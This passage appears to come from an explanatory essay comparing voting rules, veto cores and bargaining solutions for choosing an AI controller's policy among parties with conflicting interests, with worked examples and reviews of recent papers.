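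Other voting rules are harder to compute. Finding the policy that the most parties rank in their top 10% is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Standard optimisation software still applied every rule within ten minutes to a problem with 243 states, six actions and ten parties.

In that problem, a controller could inspect one of five warehouses at a time, and the parties cared about different warehouses. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well. When each of five parties cared about one warehouse, the index was about 0.02 under the max-quantile rule, compared with 0.29 under a rule that helps the worst-off party first and 0.44 under the utilitarian rule.

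We can learn little about bargaining from this comparison. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied the parties' penalties by random factors, then put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 before measuring inequality. Rules that rely on a common unit were therefore likely to do badly. They didn't test the Kalai–Smorodinsky or relative utilitarian rules, which are unaffected by such factors. They set aside the Nash product because it depends on scale, but it does so only when calculated from raw utilities instead of gains over a baseline.

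The volumes also depend on how engineers describe the controller. Suppose it has two actions, and a party wants the first one as often as possible. A policy that takes each action half the time is better for this party than half of all policies. If the engineers split the second action into two equivalent ones, the same policy is better than three quarters of all policies, so the party's score rises even though nothing has changed for it.

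Alamdari and colleagues also note that their methods need improvement to handle more than thousands of parties, states or actions, and that parties may gain by misreporting what they want. They suggest that lying would be difficult if the system learned each party's rewards by watching its behaviour, but a hospital trust that submits a written specification can still misstate what it wants.

### Later work on veto cores

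*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) replaces volume with a probability distribution over options, which the parties can choose deliberately. The paper applies this to an AI tool that drafts statements for a divided group to agree on. Suppose the tool produces 99 neutral drafts, which voters consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. Under the tool's existing voting rule, the insulting draft wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1% of voters can block it if all its members prefer the neutral drafts.

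The method draws a random sample of options, then repeatedly asks a random voter to remove the remaining option they like least. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of voters. By the method's formula, a tolerance of ten percentage points with 95% confidence requires sampling about 10,800 options. If voters can compare only two options at a time, the method needs about 58 million comparisons. A computer could make these comparisons from a table of verified probabilities, but the verifier would first have to analyse thousands of policies.

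*k-Approval Veto* (2025) studies voting rules between those that follow the majority and those that protect minorities from their worst outcomes. Two papers from November 2026 extend veto rights further. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) applies them to choosing several winners, and *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) applies them to collective rankings. A ranking could be useful on the grid because the operator would know what to run if the preferred policy failed a late check.

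### Comparison with bargaining

| | Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules | Approval-weighted veto core | Volume-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each party supplies | Cardinal utilities | A ranking and a minimum | A reward function, with any zero and unit |
| What the parties must share | A baseline | A list of options | A description of all possible policies |
| Protection | Nobody falls below the baseline | Groups can veto options | Group vetoes, or a minimum share for each party |
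| Can the result be empty? | Only if no policy is acceptable to everyone | Yes | No, if the veto core has a small tolerance |
| What remains to be decided | Nothing, except the result of any lottery | Which permitted option to use | Which option to use, under the veto core |

None of these methods needs a common unit of utility. The veto rules also need no baseline, but the parties can argue just as much about which options to list as they would about a baseline. Because vetoes depend on the whole list, the veto rules violate the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

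The Nash rule also protects groups. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested it on a small model of text generation and found that no group could block its result, whereas groups could easily block the utilitarian result when opinions were polarised. The reason is the same as for the guarantee to single parties. If three parties out of ten could each gain 1 from some policy, the Nash rule must give at least one of them a gain of 0.3 or more. This limits how badly the whole group can do, but the group can't exclude a particular policy as it could with a veto.

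An empty result can be legitimate. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* lists whether to use an AI system at all as the first collective decision. But a veto rule can also return nothing when every party would gain from an agreement. With minimums of 0.70, each of A, B and C has one approval. Under the approval-weighted veto core, the objecting party then counts as 100% and can block the policy if it prefers anything else on the list. The AI stays off, and the trust keeps its 0.25 chance when it could have had 0.65. Bargaining rules avoid this because they compare each policy with today's operation. The parties could also avoid it by approving every policy that is better for them than today's operation, in which case only B would pass.

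If lotteries count as options, the approval-weighted veto core permits every lottery that gives both parties at least 0.70, including some that are worse for both than another lottery. For example, a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A gives about (0.717, 0.70), while a 40% chance of C and a 60% chance of B gives (0.77, 0.72). The comparison test doesn't exclude the worse lottery, because it ignores which of two approved options a party prefers.

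A permitted set can also be hard to write down. Dong and colleagues report that with infinitely many options, the boundary of the disapproval veto core can be intricate. The core also isn't always convex, so a lottery between two permitted policies may be forbidden. A verifier would need a short description of such a set to check a policy against it, and nobody yet knows whether one always exists.

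Someone still has to choose from the permitted set. A grid operator might take the cheapest option, which could favour one party every time. The parties could instead apply the Nash rule to the permitted lotteries, keeping today's operation as the baseline. With minimums of 0.70, they would get about (0.70, 0.767). The trust would get 0.05 more than under B because it set its minimum above 0.65. If it claimed a minimum of 0.80, it would get 0.80 and leave the regulator with 0.70. Dong and colleagues assume that parties report their minimums truthfully, and leave incentives to future work.
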